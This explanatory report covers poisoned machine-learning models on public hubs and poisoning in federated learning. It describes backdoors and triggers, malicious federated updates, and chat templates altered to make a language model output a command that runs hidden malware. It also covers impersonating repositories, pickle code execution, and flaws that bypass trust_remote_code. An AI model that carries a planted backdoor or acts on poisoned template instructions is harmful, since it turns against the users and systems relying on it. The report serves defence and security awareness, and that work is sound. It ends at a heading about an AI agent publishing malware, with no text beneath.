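# Poisoned models on public hubs and poisoning in federated learning: how the attacks work and what stops them

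## What is a poisoned model, and why is federated learning part of the same supply chain?

A poisoned model is a machine-learning model, or a set of files shipped with one, that someone has deliberately altered to harm whoever uses it. A poisoned file may give an attacker control of the computer that opens it, or a poisoned medical classifier may misread only one kind of scan. Poisoning is a supply-chain attack because the attacker tampers with something the victim will later bring in and rely on, so it can work even when the victim's own systems are well defended.

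Poisoning can happen in two different ways. An attacker can publish a poisoned model on a public model hub such as Hugging Face, where anyone can upload and download models. Or the attacker can join a federated learning run, in which many participants train one model together, and send contributions that damage it.

### Weights, model files and fine-tuning

A trained model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that determine what it does. During training, an algorithm runs examples through the model, measures how far the outputs are from the wanted ones, and shifts each weight slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, what the model has learned from its data is spread over millions or billions of weights. A reviewer can't read these line by line like the source code of an ordinary program, and in general the only way to learn what a model does with an input is to run it.

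Developers distribute a model's weights in files, along with a configuration that describes how the layers fit together and, for a language model, a chat template, a small script that turns a conversation into the text the model reads. They long stored weights in pickle, a Python format that can run code when someone opens the file. The newer safetensors format stores only weights and descriptive data and runs no code. A poisoned model can therefore do damage through its weights, which make the model misbehave, or through a payload, meaning malicious code or a malicious instruction, in the files that contain or accompany them.

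Few organisations train a large model from scratch. Most download one and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset of their own. *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the American non-profit MITRE, describes fine-tuning as the most common way victims use open models. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that organisations become more vulnerable as they rely more on models that others have trained. Fine-tuning starts from the downloaded weights and usually changes them only slightly, so anything harmful in them may remain.

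### Backdoors, triggers and the attack success rate

A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model's weights that appears only in response to a trigger, which is a chosen input or situation. Suppose a model recognises road signs correctly in ordinary photographs but reads a stop sign as a speed limit whenever the sign carries a particular sticker, the trigger. A buyer who tests the model only on ordinary photographs will find nothing wrong.

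Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that produce the output the attacker wants. If the sign reader classifies 480 of 500 stop signs with the sticker as speed limits, the rate is 96 per cent. The rate means little without the model's accuracy on clean inputs, because a model that classified every sign as a speed limit would score 100 per cent but be obviously broken. The rate also doesn't measure how often the trigger will appear once the model is in use.

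The need for a trigger constrains the attacker. Vassilev and colleagues observe that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control over both the training data, to plant the behaviour, and the inputs at the time of use, to set it off. Someone who controls the whole model can write the behaviour into the weights without poisoning any data, but the trigger still has to occur. MITRE allows for malicious behaviour that depends on context or deployment conditions, and a trigger of that kind may occur without any further act by the attacker.

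Many poisoned models contain no backdoor. An attacker may want the model to give every user wrong answers about one topic, without a trigger, or may want it to work badly in general. Vassilev and colleagues classify these aims by the property under attack. An integrity violation makes a system produce the outputs the attacker wants, as a backdoor does. An availability breakdown denies users timely and reliable service, which an attacker can cause by making the model perform badly on everything. Routine testing reveals a model that is this badly damaged, but not a well-made backdoor.

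### One round of federated learning

Federated learning exists because some data cannot easily move. Hospitals may not pool patient records, and phone makers would rather not collect what people type. So the model goes to the data. Each participant, or client, trains on its own data and sends back an update, the change to the shared model that it proposes in that round. A central server combines the updates. One round runs as follows:

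1. The server picks a group of clients and sends each of them the current model, with weights wₜ.
2. Client k trains that model on its own nₖ examples and arrives at slightly different weights. Its update Δₖ is the difference between these local weights and wₜ.
3. The client sends Δₖ and the count nₖ to the server. The examples stay where they are.
4. The server takes the mean of the updates, giving each client influence in proportion to its number of examples, and adds the result to the old model.

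The last step is the rule known as federated averaging:

**wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + Σₖ (nₖ / n) · Δₖ**

where n is the total number of examples held by the clients in that round. In words, the new model is the old model plus the weighted mean of the clients' updates. Because the fractions nₖ / n add up to one, the server would get the same answer by averaging the clients' local models directly. The new model then goes out to the next group of clients, and the process repeats, often for hundreds of rounds or more.

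In a toy model with a single weight of 0.50, three hospitals with 100, 300 and 600 examples propose changes of +0.10, −0.02 and +0.04. The weighted mean is 0.1 × 0.10 − 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.6 × 0.04 = 0.028, so the weight moves to 0.528. If the smallest hospital maliciously proposes +10 instead, the mean becomes 1.018 and the weight jumps to 1.518. The weight moves about 36 times as far as in the honest round, even though the malicious hospital holds only a tenth of the data, because the formula does not limit the size of an update. The formula also does not check the count nₖ, which each client reports itself.

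Engineers have proposed many replacements for the plain mean, called robust aggregation rules, that limit the influence of abnormal updates. Some deployments also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the server learn only the sum of the updates. This protects clients' privacy but also stops the server from inspecting individual updates.

### What the two attacks have in common

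In both settings, the victim relies on a model or update from a stranger and cannot inspect how it was made. A company that downloads a model has all its weights but did not see the training. A federated server receives an update, or only a sum of updates, but does not see the data or computation behind it. An honest hospital with unusual patients may send an update that looks much like one from a dishonest client pursuing a specific target.

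A company downloading a model can ask for provenance, a verifiable record of who made the model, from what, and how, and can refuse models that lack it. But the operator of a federated server cannot ask to see the training data without defeating the purpose of federated learning, which is designed to keep that data from the server.

Vassilev and colleagues use the term "model control" for an attacker's power over a model's parameters, which an attacker can gain by inserting a trigger into the model or by sending malicious local updates in federated learning. They also say that model poisoning is most prevalent in federated learning and in supply-chain attacks. This lists federated learning alongside supply-chain attacks, not as one of them, so the case for treating a federated client as a supplier rests more on the shared dependence than on an official label. The case is still good, and a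 model can pass through both routes in practice. A federated run may start from a model that the server's operator downloaded from a hub, and a model from a poisoned run may end up on a hub, where the next user cannot tell which clients took part.

### How the two attackers' powers differ

The averaging formula gives a compact way to compare them. Let α be the attacker's share of the examples counted in a round, δ the attacker's update and h the weighted mean of the honest clients' updates. Then

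**wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + α · δ + (1 − α) · h**

A hub attack is in effect the case where α equals one and a single round is enough, because the attacker chooses the published weights. A federated attacker usually has a small α. If α is one per cent, an update of ordinary size barely changes the mean, so the attacker must send larger updates, control more clients or attack for more rounds. The server may not pick the attacker's client in a given round. Honest clients also keep training, and their updates can gradually undo the attacker's changes.

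The hub attacker can also tamper with more than the weights, because a published model comes with its architecture, configuration, templates and sometimes executable code. A federated client ordinarily sends numbers in a shape that the server has fixed in advance, which leaves little room for a payload. Most federated poisoning therefore targets only the weights.

The two attacks also differ in timing. Someone who publishes a poisoned model does so once and waits, without knowing who will download it. An attacker can also publish a harmless version, gather users and then swap in a malicious one, which MITRE calls a rug pull. A downloaded copy does not change, so the victim can examine it for as long as they like. An attacker in federated learning knows which model they are attacking, receives the current version whenever the server picks their client, and can adjust their next update accordingly.

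An attacker's knowledge depends on their place in the supply chain. In their taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues define a white-box attack as one in which the attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data, architecture and training settings. A hub attacker who trained the model knows all of that, at least until a victim fine-tunes it. A federated client sees the architecture and current weights but not the other clients' data, which fits the taxonomy's definition of a gray-box attack.

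The most useful difference for a defender may be that a federated server does not have to identify the attacker. It can do well enough by keeping every client's influence small, though this risks underweighting honest clients whose data are unusual. A company that suspects a downloaded model can reject it entirely, but it has to decide whether that particular model is poisoned.

### Where MITRE's catalogue places these attacks

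MITRE groups attack techniques by tactic, meaning what the attacker is trying to achieve at that point, and grades each technique as feasible, demonstrated or realized. "Realized" means that attackers have used the technique in real incidents. Publishing a poisoned model used to have its own entry, AML.T0058, Publish Poisoned Models. According to PromptRiskDB's *Publish Poisoned Models*, a third-party copy of the entry, MITRE graded the technique "realized" and listed one mitigation, an AI bill of materials, which is a list of the models, datasets and software that a system is built from. The entry also had three case studies, one of a real incident and two of researchers' exercises.

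The July 2026 release no longer includes T0058 or two related entries: T0019, which MITRE D3FEND's *Publish Poisoned Datasets* still defines, and T0104, which is still in MITRE D3FEND's *Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool*. D3FEND is MITRE's companion catalogue of defences. The release instead has AML.T0115, Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts, dated 31 July 2026, with one sub-entry each for datasets, models and agent tools. It is a safe inference that T0115 replaces the three older entries, because its sub-entries match the missing numbers one for one and its description of poisoned models keeps the old distinction between a new model and a doctored version of an existing one. T0058 in older material can therefore be read as T0115.001. The old number will remain in use for a while, as MITRE D3FEND's *Publish Poisoned Models* still listed it in late August 2026.

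The definition changed along with the number. The old one referred to a "public location", while the new parent entry covers public or shared channels, so a registry shared among a few companies now clearly counts. The new text also lists what an attacker may have altered (weights, configuration, architecture, serialized code and other components), whereas the old text did not define "poisoned".

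MITRE also changed the defences it lists against publishing a poisoned model. It removed the bill of materials and added two measures for the hub to take before making a model available: testing submissions for backdoors and other unexpected behaviour, and scanning them for unsafe file formats, embedded code and malware. This makes better sense, because a list of components kept by the victim cannot stop a stranger from uploading a model, and only the hub can. MITRE still lists the bill of materials against the later steps, where the victim takes the model in and runs it.

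Those steps have entries of their own, and a complete attack through a hub passes through four of them:

| Entry | What happens | Tactic | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0018, Manipulate AI Model | The attacker alters the weights, the architecture or the bundled files | AI Attack Staging; Persistence | Realized |
| T0115.001, Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts: Models | The attacker puts the model where victims will find it | Resource Development | Realized |
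| T0010.003, AI Supply Chain Compromise: Model | The victim brings the model into its own system | Initial Access | Realized |
| T0011.000, User Execution: Unsafe AI Artifacts | The victim loads the model or sends it a request | Execution | Realized |

The rows follow the order of events in this attack, which differs from the order in the catalogue's own chart, where AI Attack Staging comes near the end.

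Splitting the attack into steps is useful because each step gives a different party a chance to stop it. It also shows where the evidence is thin. Under T0018, MITRE grades embedding malware in model files (T0018.002) as realized, but it grades three other techniques only as demonstrated: poisoning the weights (T0018.000), changing the architecture (T0018.001), and tampering with chat templates and similar prompt-building logic (T0018.003, added in July 2026). By these grades, real attackers have so far used models mainly to carry ordinary malicious code, and the subtler attacks on behaviour come from researchers. This may reflect what attackers do, but it may also reflect what defenders can notice, since malware in a file is far easier to find than a backdoor in the weights.

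The wording of T0011.000 changed at the same time. Under the new wording, an unsafe model need not exploit a software flaw, because an attacker can use features that the software supports on purpose, such as templates, to change what a model outputs or what an AI agent does. Patching alone will not prevent attacks that use these features.

Federated learning fits the catalogue less well, since none of the entries on supply-chain compromise, model manipulation, data poisoning or publishing mentions it. The closest entry for a client that sends doctored updates is T0018.000, which includes interfering with a model's training process by means other than poisoned data or direct edits. A client that follows the protocol but trains on corrupted local data belongs under T0020, Training Data Poisoning. The server may be unable to tell these two cases apart, because both reach it as an update.

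Some of the defences listed under the borrowed entries do not suit federated learning. MITRE's measures against T0018.000 include cleaning the training data, recording where datasets came from and signing the model. A federated server cannot clean data it never receives, and a signature on the finished model proves only that nobody changed it after signing. Testing the finished model is still applicable in federated learning.

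### How NIST's taxonomy compares

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the stage of learning at which they occur and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. Their taxonomy explicitly includes federated learning, so it is the easier one to use for that case. They distinguish data poisoning, where the attacker controls part of the training data, from model poisoning, where the attacker controls the model and its parameters, and a corrupt client can do either.

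NIST and MITRE define model poisoning differently. NIST's definition includes malicious code that a supplier adds to a model, whereas MITRE limits "Poison AI Model" to changes to the weights and classifies malicious code separately. "Model poisoning" may therefore refer to a backdoor in one incident report and malware in another.

The NIST index lists model poisoning of predictive systems, such as classifiers, under three identifiers. NISTAML.011 covers poisoning meant to make the system unavailable, such as when a federated client wrecks the shared model. NISTAML.026 covers poisoning meant to violate the system's integrity, such as when a client plants a backdoor. NISTAML.051 covers supply-chain attacks, including poisoned downloads, whatever the attacker's goal. Anyone who builds a tracking system on these identifiers should check them first, because NIST announced in June 2025 that it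 had found an error on the first page of Vassilev and colleagues' index.

For generative systems, the index lists model poisoning only under the supply-chain number. That half of the scheme therefore has no exact entry for an attack that uses doctored updates to poison the federated fine-tuning of a language model. The closest matches are the general entries for data poisoning and backdoor poisoning.

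## How does a poisoned model on a public hub reach its victims?

An attacker who has published a poisoned model still needs someone to choose it from among many others. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. (A repository is the folder, with its own web page, where a publisher keeps a model's files.) Few users can examine a model properly, so most go by its name, its description, its download count and whether it appears in the hub's list of trending models, all of which an attacker can easily fake.

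A model's address on Hugging Face has the form Author/ModelName, where Author is the account name. Account names are unique, but different accounts can use the same model name, so only the account name identifies the publisher.

### Lookalike names and copied descriptions

Typosquatting, or namesquatting, means registering a name that a hurried user will mistake for a known one. Attackers have also used it on PyPI and npm, the public repositories of Python and JavaScript packages, as the security company Protect AI points out. It works on a model hub because users tend to search for the model's name and pay little attention to the account, and because anyone can register an unused account name. The attacker then copies the genuine model card, the publisher's description of the model and how to use it, which takes seconds because the card is public text.

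Lookalikes are common, but most may be harmless. In 2025, academic researchers compared the names of 1,020,755 models on Hugging Face with those of the 100 most downloaded and found 1,574 potentially malicious lookalikes. Of these, 10.4 per cent, or about 164 models, had suspicious or harmful characteristics. An honest derivative can resemble an imitation because people who fine-tune or convert a popular model often keep its name in the title of their own version. The researchers also checked 127,011 organisation accounts and found 302 with names that imitated others, of which 4.8 per cent, or about 14, showed explicit malicious intent. Their method could miss some attacks, since a lookalike of a newly released model would not count until the original reached the top 100.

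Hugging Face could hold a new repository for review when its name or card closely matches that of a well-known publisher. Comparing text is easy, but reviewers would have to approve many honest derivatives. Users can protect themselves by following the link to the hub from the developer's own website, or by copying the full address from there, including the account name.

### The fake OpenAI Privacy Filter

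In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text (The Hacker News, 2026). Its address is openai/privacy-filter. On 7 May, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer found malware in a repository at Open-OSS/privacy-filter (*Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"*, 2026). The account name used "OSS", a common abbreviation for open-source software, rather than a misspelling of "openai", so a user could easily take the account for OpenAI's open-source branch.

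The attacker had copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's own PDF about the model, so anyone who followed the link to check the model would have found a genuine document. But the attacker changed the instructions for use, telling users to download the repository and run a script on Windows, or a Python program on Linux or macOS.

The program first printed fake training output to look like an ordinary model loader. It then fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it out of sight. On Windows this led to an infostealer, which is malware that collects saved passwords, browser sessions, cryptocurrency wallets and similar data. On Linux and macOS the attempt failed silently. Users started the malware themselves by following the model card's instructions, so the attacker did not need a software flaw or doctored weights.

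The repository reached first place in the trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. In the first version of its advisory, published while the repository was still trending, HiddenLayer called the downloads "likely artificially inflated". By the revised version of 8 May it thought both numbers "almost certainly" inflated. Its evidence is the names of the accounts that liked the repository:

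| Pattern of the account name | Accounts |
|---|---|
| First name, last name and three digits | 504 |
| Adjective, noun and four digits | 153 |
| Anything else | 10 |

Of the 667 accounts that liked the model, 657 (98.5 per cent) had names that looked machine-made, which is strong evidence that the likes were fake. The evidence about the downloads is weaker because HiddenLayer published no similar breakdown of them. Nearly four downloads a second is suspicious for an unknown account, but a new OpenAI release attracts real interest, and topping the trending list attracts more. Some of the 244,000 downloads were probably genuine, but nobody has said publicly how many.

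Some of the accounts that had liked the repository also followed an account named anthfu. HiddenLayer found six more repositories there, all uploaded on 24 April and labelled as versions of popular models such as Qwen and DeepSeek. They contained a nearly identical program that fetched its command from the same address. Hugging Face removed the fake Privacy Filter after HiddenLayer reported it.

A user could have avoided the attack by checking the account name against OpenAI's own announcement. Refusing to run a stranger's program would also have worked, even if no one had spotted the fake name. The hub could keep repositories from new accounts out of the trending list until someone has looked at them.

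### The substituted Qwen2 models

Attackers can aim the same deception at people who run servers. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, a Russian news article, summarises a technical report by Pluto Security on a campaign that began in September 2026. The company found 31 malicious repositories across seven Hugging Face accounts. The attacker presented them as small test versions of Qwen2, Alibaba's family of language models, hoping to catch owners of GPU servers who run models through Xinference and GPUStack.

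A tiny test model is a good disguise. People setting up a server often load a small model just to test the setup, and they probably check its origin less carefully than that of a model they plan to use.

The most popular of the 31 repositories contained a script instead of a model. The script installed a cryptominer, which uses the victim's hardware to earn cryptocurrency for the attacker, and hid it under the name of a system process. Some versions also gave the attacker remote access. The script ran only if the user had switched on a setting that lets a model's own Python code run, so the attack relied on users who enable this setting for publishers they do not know.

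*Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes an earlier use of the same disguise, a fake Qwen2 model from March of that year. It also had no real weights, only a 10.2-kilobyte file that gave the attacker remote access to the victim's machine, and it had 108 downloads in three days. The hub could automatically check whether a repository presented as a language model contains files large enough to be one. Attackers would soon respond by adding genuine weights, which they can copy for free, but the check would remove the simplest fakes.

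### Fake organisation accounts

Companies usually publish on Hugging Face through an organisation account, which several employees can join. MITRE's catalogue includes a 2023 exercise in which a security researcher registered such accounts in the names of real companies. Employees of those companies found the accounts, assumed they were official and asked to join. The researcher then had full access to any models the employees uploaded, and could replace them with malicious versions. The researcher also showed that malware inside a model could give an attacker access to a company's own systems.

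Unlike an ordinary lookalike, this account used the employer's correct name, so an employee who checked the name would have found a match. Colleagues who had already joined would have made the account more convincing. The attack depends on the hub giving an organisation's name to the first person who asks for it, and on employees assuming that an account with their employer's name belongs to their employer.

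Protect AI notes that Hugging Face has a process for verifying organisations. A verified account is better evidence of who published a model than a name alone, provided the hub has checked that the applicant controls something only the real company has, such as its web domain. But a missing verification mark is weak evidence of fraud, since honest publishers may never have applied. Verification would protect users better if Hugging Face required it before anyone could use an established company's name. Meanwhile, a company can register its own name on the major hubs, even if it has nothing to publish, and tell its staff which account is official.

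### Re-registered names

An attacker can sometimes take over a name that victims already trust. When a user or organisation deletes its Hugging Face account, the name returns to the pool of available names, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Anyone can then register it. The attack proceeds as follows:

1. A developer publishes a model, and other people write its address into their software or add it to a catalogue of models.
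2. The developer deletes the account, or moves the model elsewhere and gives up the old name.
3. The attacker registers the old account name and publishes a malicious model under the old model name.
4. Software that still asks for the old address receives the attacker's model.

The victim in this case may have checked everything carefully when they first chose the model. Their mistake was to let software fetch it again by name, assuming that the name would always lead to the same publisher. Cloud providers can make the same mistake on behalf of their customers. Unit 42's first case study was Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and running AI systems. Unit 42 reported the problem to Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face, but says the core issue remains for any organisation that fetches models by name alone.

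Hugging Face could prevent this by never reissuing a name that someone has used to publish a model. The inconvenience seems small, since a newcomer can pick another name. Users can keep their own copy of the model, or pin an exact version so that their software loads only that version.

### Inflated popularity

A larger campaign followed the fake Privacy Filter and its false likes. Researchers at the security company JFrog uncovered it in late November 2026, and TechRadar described it in *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*. The attackers offered cheating tools for the game Roblox through at least 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces, which are small applications that run in the browser, and sent visitors through the code-sharing site GitHub to an infostealer. They also created at least 201 model repositories, but some were empty, and models were not the main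 route.

The campaign still matters for models because it shows how easily an attacker can fake a reputation. The GitHub accounts exchanged about 340,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes, or roughly 200 per repository. On Hugging Face, 175 accounts hosted the pages, and most of them were created the year before, so a hub that flags only new accounts would miss them.

Inflating a repository's popularity works because users treat popularity as a recommendation and because the hub ranks repositories partly by it, so more people see the fake ones. A better ranking would give little weight to accounts that act together, such as those that all like the same obscure repositories within a few hours. Users can stop treating likes as a reason to trust a model.

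### A harmless version first

In a rug pull, an attacker replaces a harmless model with a malicious one. This works because Hugging Face lets owners change the files at an existing address, and many users let their software fetch the latest version without checking what changed.

Düzgün found a variant in November 2026 and described it as "plant first and arm later". The owner of two language models had hidden Windows malware at the end of the model files, where ordinary software never reads it. At first, nothing in the repositories would start it. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model File* (2026), an update on 26 November changed the chat template so that the models began every reply with a command that would unpack and run the malware. Testing the models' answers before that date would have found nothing wrong, although inspecting the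 files closely could have revealed the extra data.

The malicious version can reach victims even if it is online only briefly. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* reports that the security company Zafran warned that the owner of a popular repository could publish a malicious change and soon undo it. Some users would probably download the model in that time, and anyone who checked the repository afterwards would see the harmless version. Zafran's warning concerned a flaw that Hugging Face has since fixed in one of its software libraries, but the same tactic would work against any user who always downloads the latest version.

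Pinning a version and reviewing every change before adopting it would stop both of these attacks, as long as the pinned version is clean. It would not have stopped the fake Privacy Filter from changing its behaviour. The program in that repository fetched its command from an outside site, so the attacker could swap in a new payload without changing any file on the hub. For the same reason, scanning a repository after every update helps but is not enough when its code can download more code.

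### Why download counts measure neither victims nor safety

The 2026 cases do not support using download counts to measure the size of an attack, as news reports often do, or treating a high count as a sign that a model is safe, as users often do.

| Malicious models | Reported downloads | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Fake Privacy Filter (HiddenLayer) | About 244,000 in under 18 hours | How many were automated, and how many people then ran the program on Windows |
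| Most popular fake Qwen2 (Antipov) | 28,412 by 28 October | How many users had allowed the model's code to run |
| Five models, including the two armed by an update (Düzgün) | 2,428 by 27 November | How many of the downloads came before the update |

A model's download count does not measure how many people it has harmed. The same person may download a model several times, an automated test may fetch it every night, and security researchers download suspicious models to study them. The attacker can also run a script that downloads the model repeatedly. Downloading only transfers the files, and harm requires a further step, such as loading them or following an instruction.

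Düzgün's title nevertheless describes the 2,428 downloads as "2400+ victims". The two models that received the update account for 1,946 of those downloads, but the update came only a day before the report. ThreatRoundup points out that copies downloaded before the update contain the payload but not the change that activates it. Most of those 1,946 copies were therefore probably inactive when Düzgün published.

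There is better evidence of harm in the Qwen2 case. Antipov reports that Pluto Security estimated the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000 in cryptocurrency. Its researchers also saw nine machines, apparently from one cluster, start mining at the same time and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator had intervened. These observations show that the campaign had victims, but they aren't enough to estimate how many, and Pluto Security warns against counting downloads as infected servers.

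The hub's download count can also understate how widely a model is used. A company may download a model once and copy it to hundreds of its own machines, and the hub doesn't count those copies. It also doesn't count downloads from other services where an attacker may publish. ThreatRoundup, for example, lists a mirror on Ollama, another site for sharing models, under the same account name as three of the five models in Düzgün's count.

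A high download count does not show that a model is safe, even when every download is genuine. Most people who download a model do not inspect it, and an infostealer runs without obvious signs, so its victims may have no reason to warn others.

### What the hub controls, and what it leaves open

Hugging Face has automated scanning, organisation verification and abuse reporting. These controls limited several of the attacks, but each still allows others.

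Scanners missed the main fake Qwen2 model and several of the other malicious repositories. Even when a scanner detects a malicious file, the hub may only display a warning. Ali (2026), in *Malicious ML Model Report*, describes a repository that was still publicly available on 5 May 2026 although Hugging Face had flagged it as unsafe. A warning helps someone who reads the page, but people whose software downloads the files automatically may never see it. Blocking downloads of flagged files by default would protect them too, but it would cause some inconvenience to publishers whose files the scanner flagged by mistake.

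Reports from outside researchers have led to most of the known removals. Hugging Face removes repositories and accounts, but an attacker can create new ones almost at once. After Hugging Face and the Chinese hub ModelScope deleted the accounts behind the first fake Qwen2 models, 19 more repositories appeared within days. A copy of the main one was still available from another account when Antipov's article came out. On 24 November 2026, JFrog found a fake version of Meta's Llama language model that contained a program for stealing credentials. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that the same account returned five hours later under a new name, with a second model that had no weights. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the attacker's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim, so a fast response can work.

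But someone has to notice a problem before they can report it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Phishers Abuse Hugging Face's AI Site Builder to Spoof Big Brands* covers a search by Aikido Security, which found 42 phishing pages on Hugging Face Spaces in October 2026. They imitated 28 brands, including Microsoft and PayPal, and 23 of the pages had been online for more than a year. All 42 were offline within two weeks of Aikido's report. These were web pages, not models, and Aikido could not tell how many people they had deceived, but they show that an obvious imitation can stay on the hub for a long time until someone looks for it.

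Aikido recommended that platforms screen such pages at publication. Hubs could screen models in a similar way, starting with impersonation, which is easier to recognise than malicious code. The fake Privacy Filter had the same name as a model OpenAI had released only weeks earlier, and its model card was almost identical, so a simple comparison would have flagged it before anyone analysed the program inside.

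## How can a model's files attack a computer or an AI agent when the weights are harmless?

An attacker can harm whoever downloads a model without changing its weights, because software also acts on other contents of the repository. A pickle file can run code when a program loads it. A repository can include Python files for the loading library to run. A chat template can add hidden instructions to the text that a language model reads. The model may then print a harmful command, or run one if it is working as an AI agent, which is a language model connected to tools such as a command line.

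Malicious pickle files and repository code cause harm while the model is loading. A poisoned template usually runs no code of its own and takes effect during conversation, so it needs different defences.

### Why opening a pickle file can run code

Python's pickle format can save almost any Python object, including a trained model. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the object. Many only place a number or a piece of text in memory. Others make Python import a function by name and call it with values from the file. Legitimate files need such calls because Python often uses a special function to rebuild a complicated object. But the format doesn't limit which functions can be called, so an attacker can choose one that runs commands on the computer.

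Python carries out each instruction in a pickle file as it reaches it, without reading the whole file first. The security company ReversingLabs tested the effect of this in early 2025, after finding two malicious models on Hugging Face in the format of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. Malicious code at the start of each model's pickle file opened a reverse shell, a connection through which an attacker can type commands on the victim's computer. The files also had a fault that made loading end in an error. To find out whether the error protected the user, the researchers made harmless pickle files that wrote a line of text to the disk, and put a similar fault in one of them. Python reported an error when it opened the faulty file, but only after writing the text. Malicious code may therefore have run even if a model fails to load.

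Hugging Face's scanner had not flagged either model. ReversingLabs reported them on 20 January, and Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours and improved the scanner. They probably harmed few people, if any, because PyTorch's standard loading function could not open them as published and they did not imitate a well-known model. ReversingLabs thought they looked more like a test of the method than a real attack.

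### What safetensors and restricted loading change

A safetensors file starts with a description of each block of weights, including its name, shape and position. The rest of the file holds the weights as numbers, which the loader copies into memory. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so a malicious file cannot make the loader run code the way a pickle file can.

Restricted loading keeps the older format but limits what a file may do. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, compared the options in five widely used machine-learning libraries, including these:

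| How the user loads the model | What limits the code that can run | What the user still has to supply or judge |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle without restrictions | Nothing | Whether to trust the file at all |
| PyTorch pickle with the `weights_only` setting on | The loader accepts only blocks of numbers and simple values | The model's architecture, from another source |
| Keras file in "safe mode" | The loader refuses layers with embedded Python code | Whether to allow custom components |
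| Skops, for scikit-learn models | The loader refuses any type of object outside a trusted list | Whether each refused object is safe |
| ONNX | The file can use only a fixed set of operations | A way to convert the model, which many scikit-learn models lack |

Some of these protections have had flaws. Digregorio and colleagues analysed loaders advertised as both secure and able to restore a complete model. They found six previously unknown vulnerabilities, including the first officially recognised ones in Keras's safe mode. Each let a malicious file run any code. The researchers conclude that a file format cannot guarantee safe loading. A format that restores a complete model has to describe its custom parts, and the software that rebuilds those parts from the description can contain mistakes. The researchers also surveyed practitioners and found that wording about security in the documentation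 led them to trust these protections despite the weaknesses.

*Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) found that PyTorch files and other pickle variants made up over 55 per cent of the models on Hugging Face in July 2024. That count is now more than two years old, and PyTorch has since made restricted loading the default, starting with version 2.6, so an old pickle file is less dangerous to someone with current software.

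Safetensors and `weights_only` both leave out the model's architecture. The loading library supplies it for common models, but for unusual ones it often comes from the repository as Python code.

### Code that the repository supplies

A user normally loads a model from Hugging Face by giving a library the repository's address. The library reads the configuration file to identify the model's architecture. If the library already includes code for that architecture, it uses that code to build the model and fills in the downloaded weights. If not, the configuration file can point to Python files in the repository, which the library has to run to build the model.

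The `trust_remote_code` setting controls whether the library may run code that comes with a model, and it is off by default. If a user switches it on, the code runs with that user's access to files, passwords and the network. The setting does not examine the code or identify the publisher, so it protects only people who leave it off or who read the files first. Storing the weights as safetensors does not prevent this kind of attack, because the code is in a separate file.

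Leaving the setting off also blocks legitimate models that need custom code. An academic study of five model-sharing platforms examined about 45,000 repositories with such code, and most of their publishers are presumably honest. A new architecture may need custom code for months before the main libraries include it. Users therefore get used to switching the setting on, which makes it easy to abuse, as attackers did with the fake Qwen2 models of September 2026.

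### How the diffusers flaws defeated the setting

The setting is useful only if the library obeys it. On 27 July 2026 the security company Zafran published flaws in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating models, that let a repository run code while `trust_remote_code` was off. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the library has roughly seven million downloads a month. It fetched a model in two steps:

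1. It requested the configuration file and checked whether the file called for custom code.
2. It made a second request for the model's files and loaded any custom code that they called for.

The check and the loader could read different code. In one flaw, they used different rules to look for custom code, so the check missed a file that the loader then ran. In another, a repository's owner could change the configuration between the check's request and the loader's. Zafran measured a gap of about 0.3 seconds between the two requests. This attack worked only on victims who had no earlier copy of the model.

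If 10,000 people a day download a popular model for the first time, at an even rate, then on average 10,000 × 0.3 seconds / 86,400 seconds ≈ 0.035 of them are between the two requests at any moment. The owner would have to make the change about 29 times to expect one victim. This difficulty probably explains why the flaw has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10 while the others have 8.8.

Zafran found three more variants with the same cause. In one, the library skipped the check when it loaded a model from a folder on the user's disk. This would have exposed some cautious users, such as a company that copies models to an internal server and assumes the setting still applies there.

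Zafran had reported the first two flaws on 19 March, and Hugging Face released a corrected version, 0.38.0, on 1 May, almost three months before the details became public. The new version runs the check when it loads custom code, so it checks the same code it is about to run. Old versions can remain for a long time in container images, the ready-made software bundles that companies copy from machine to machine, and updating a developer's laptop does not update those images.

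The same setting had already failed because of a different flaw, described in *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026). Researchers at Pluto disclosed the flaw in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for language models and many other kinds of models. The library copied values from a model's configuration file straight into its internal settings, including some that no outsider should control. One of these settings could make the library download and run code from another repository without warning.

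That flaw affected only machines with an optional package called kernels, which is common on GPU servers. Vulnerable versions of Transformers were downloaded about 232 million times before the fix. The number of exposed machines was probably far smaller, because many users don't have the package and automated systems download the same library repeatedly. Even so, someone who had left `trust_remote_code` off and taken every other precaution could have run an attacker's code just by loading a model.

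### The AI agent that published credential-stealing models

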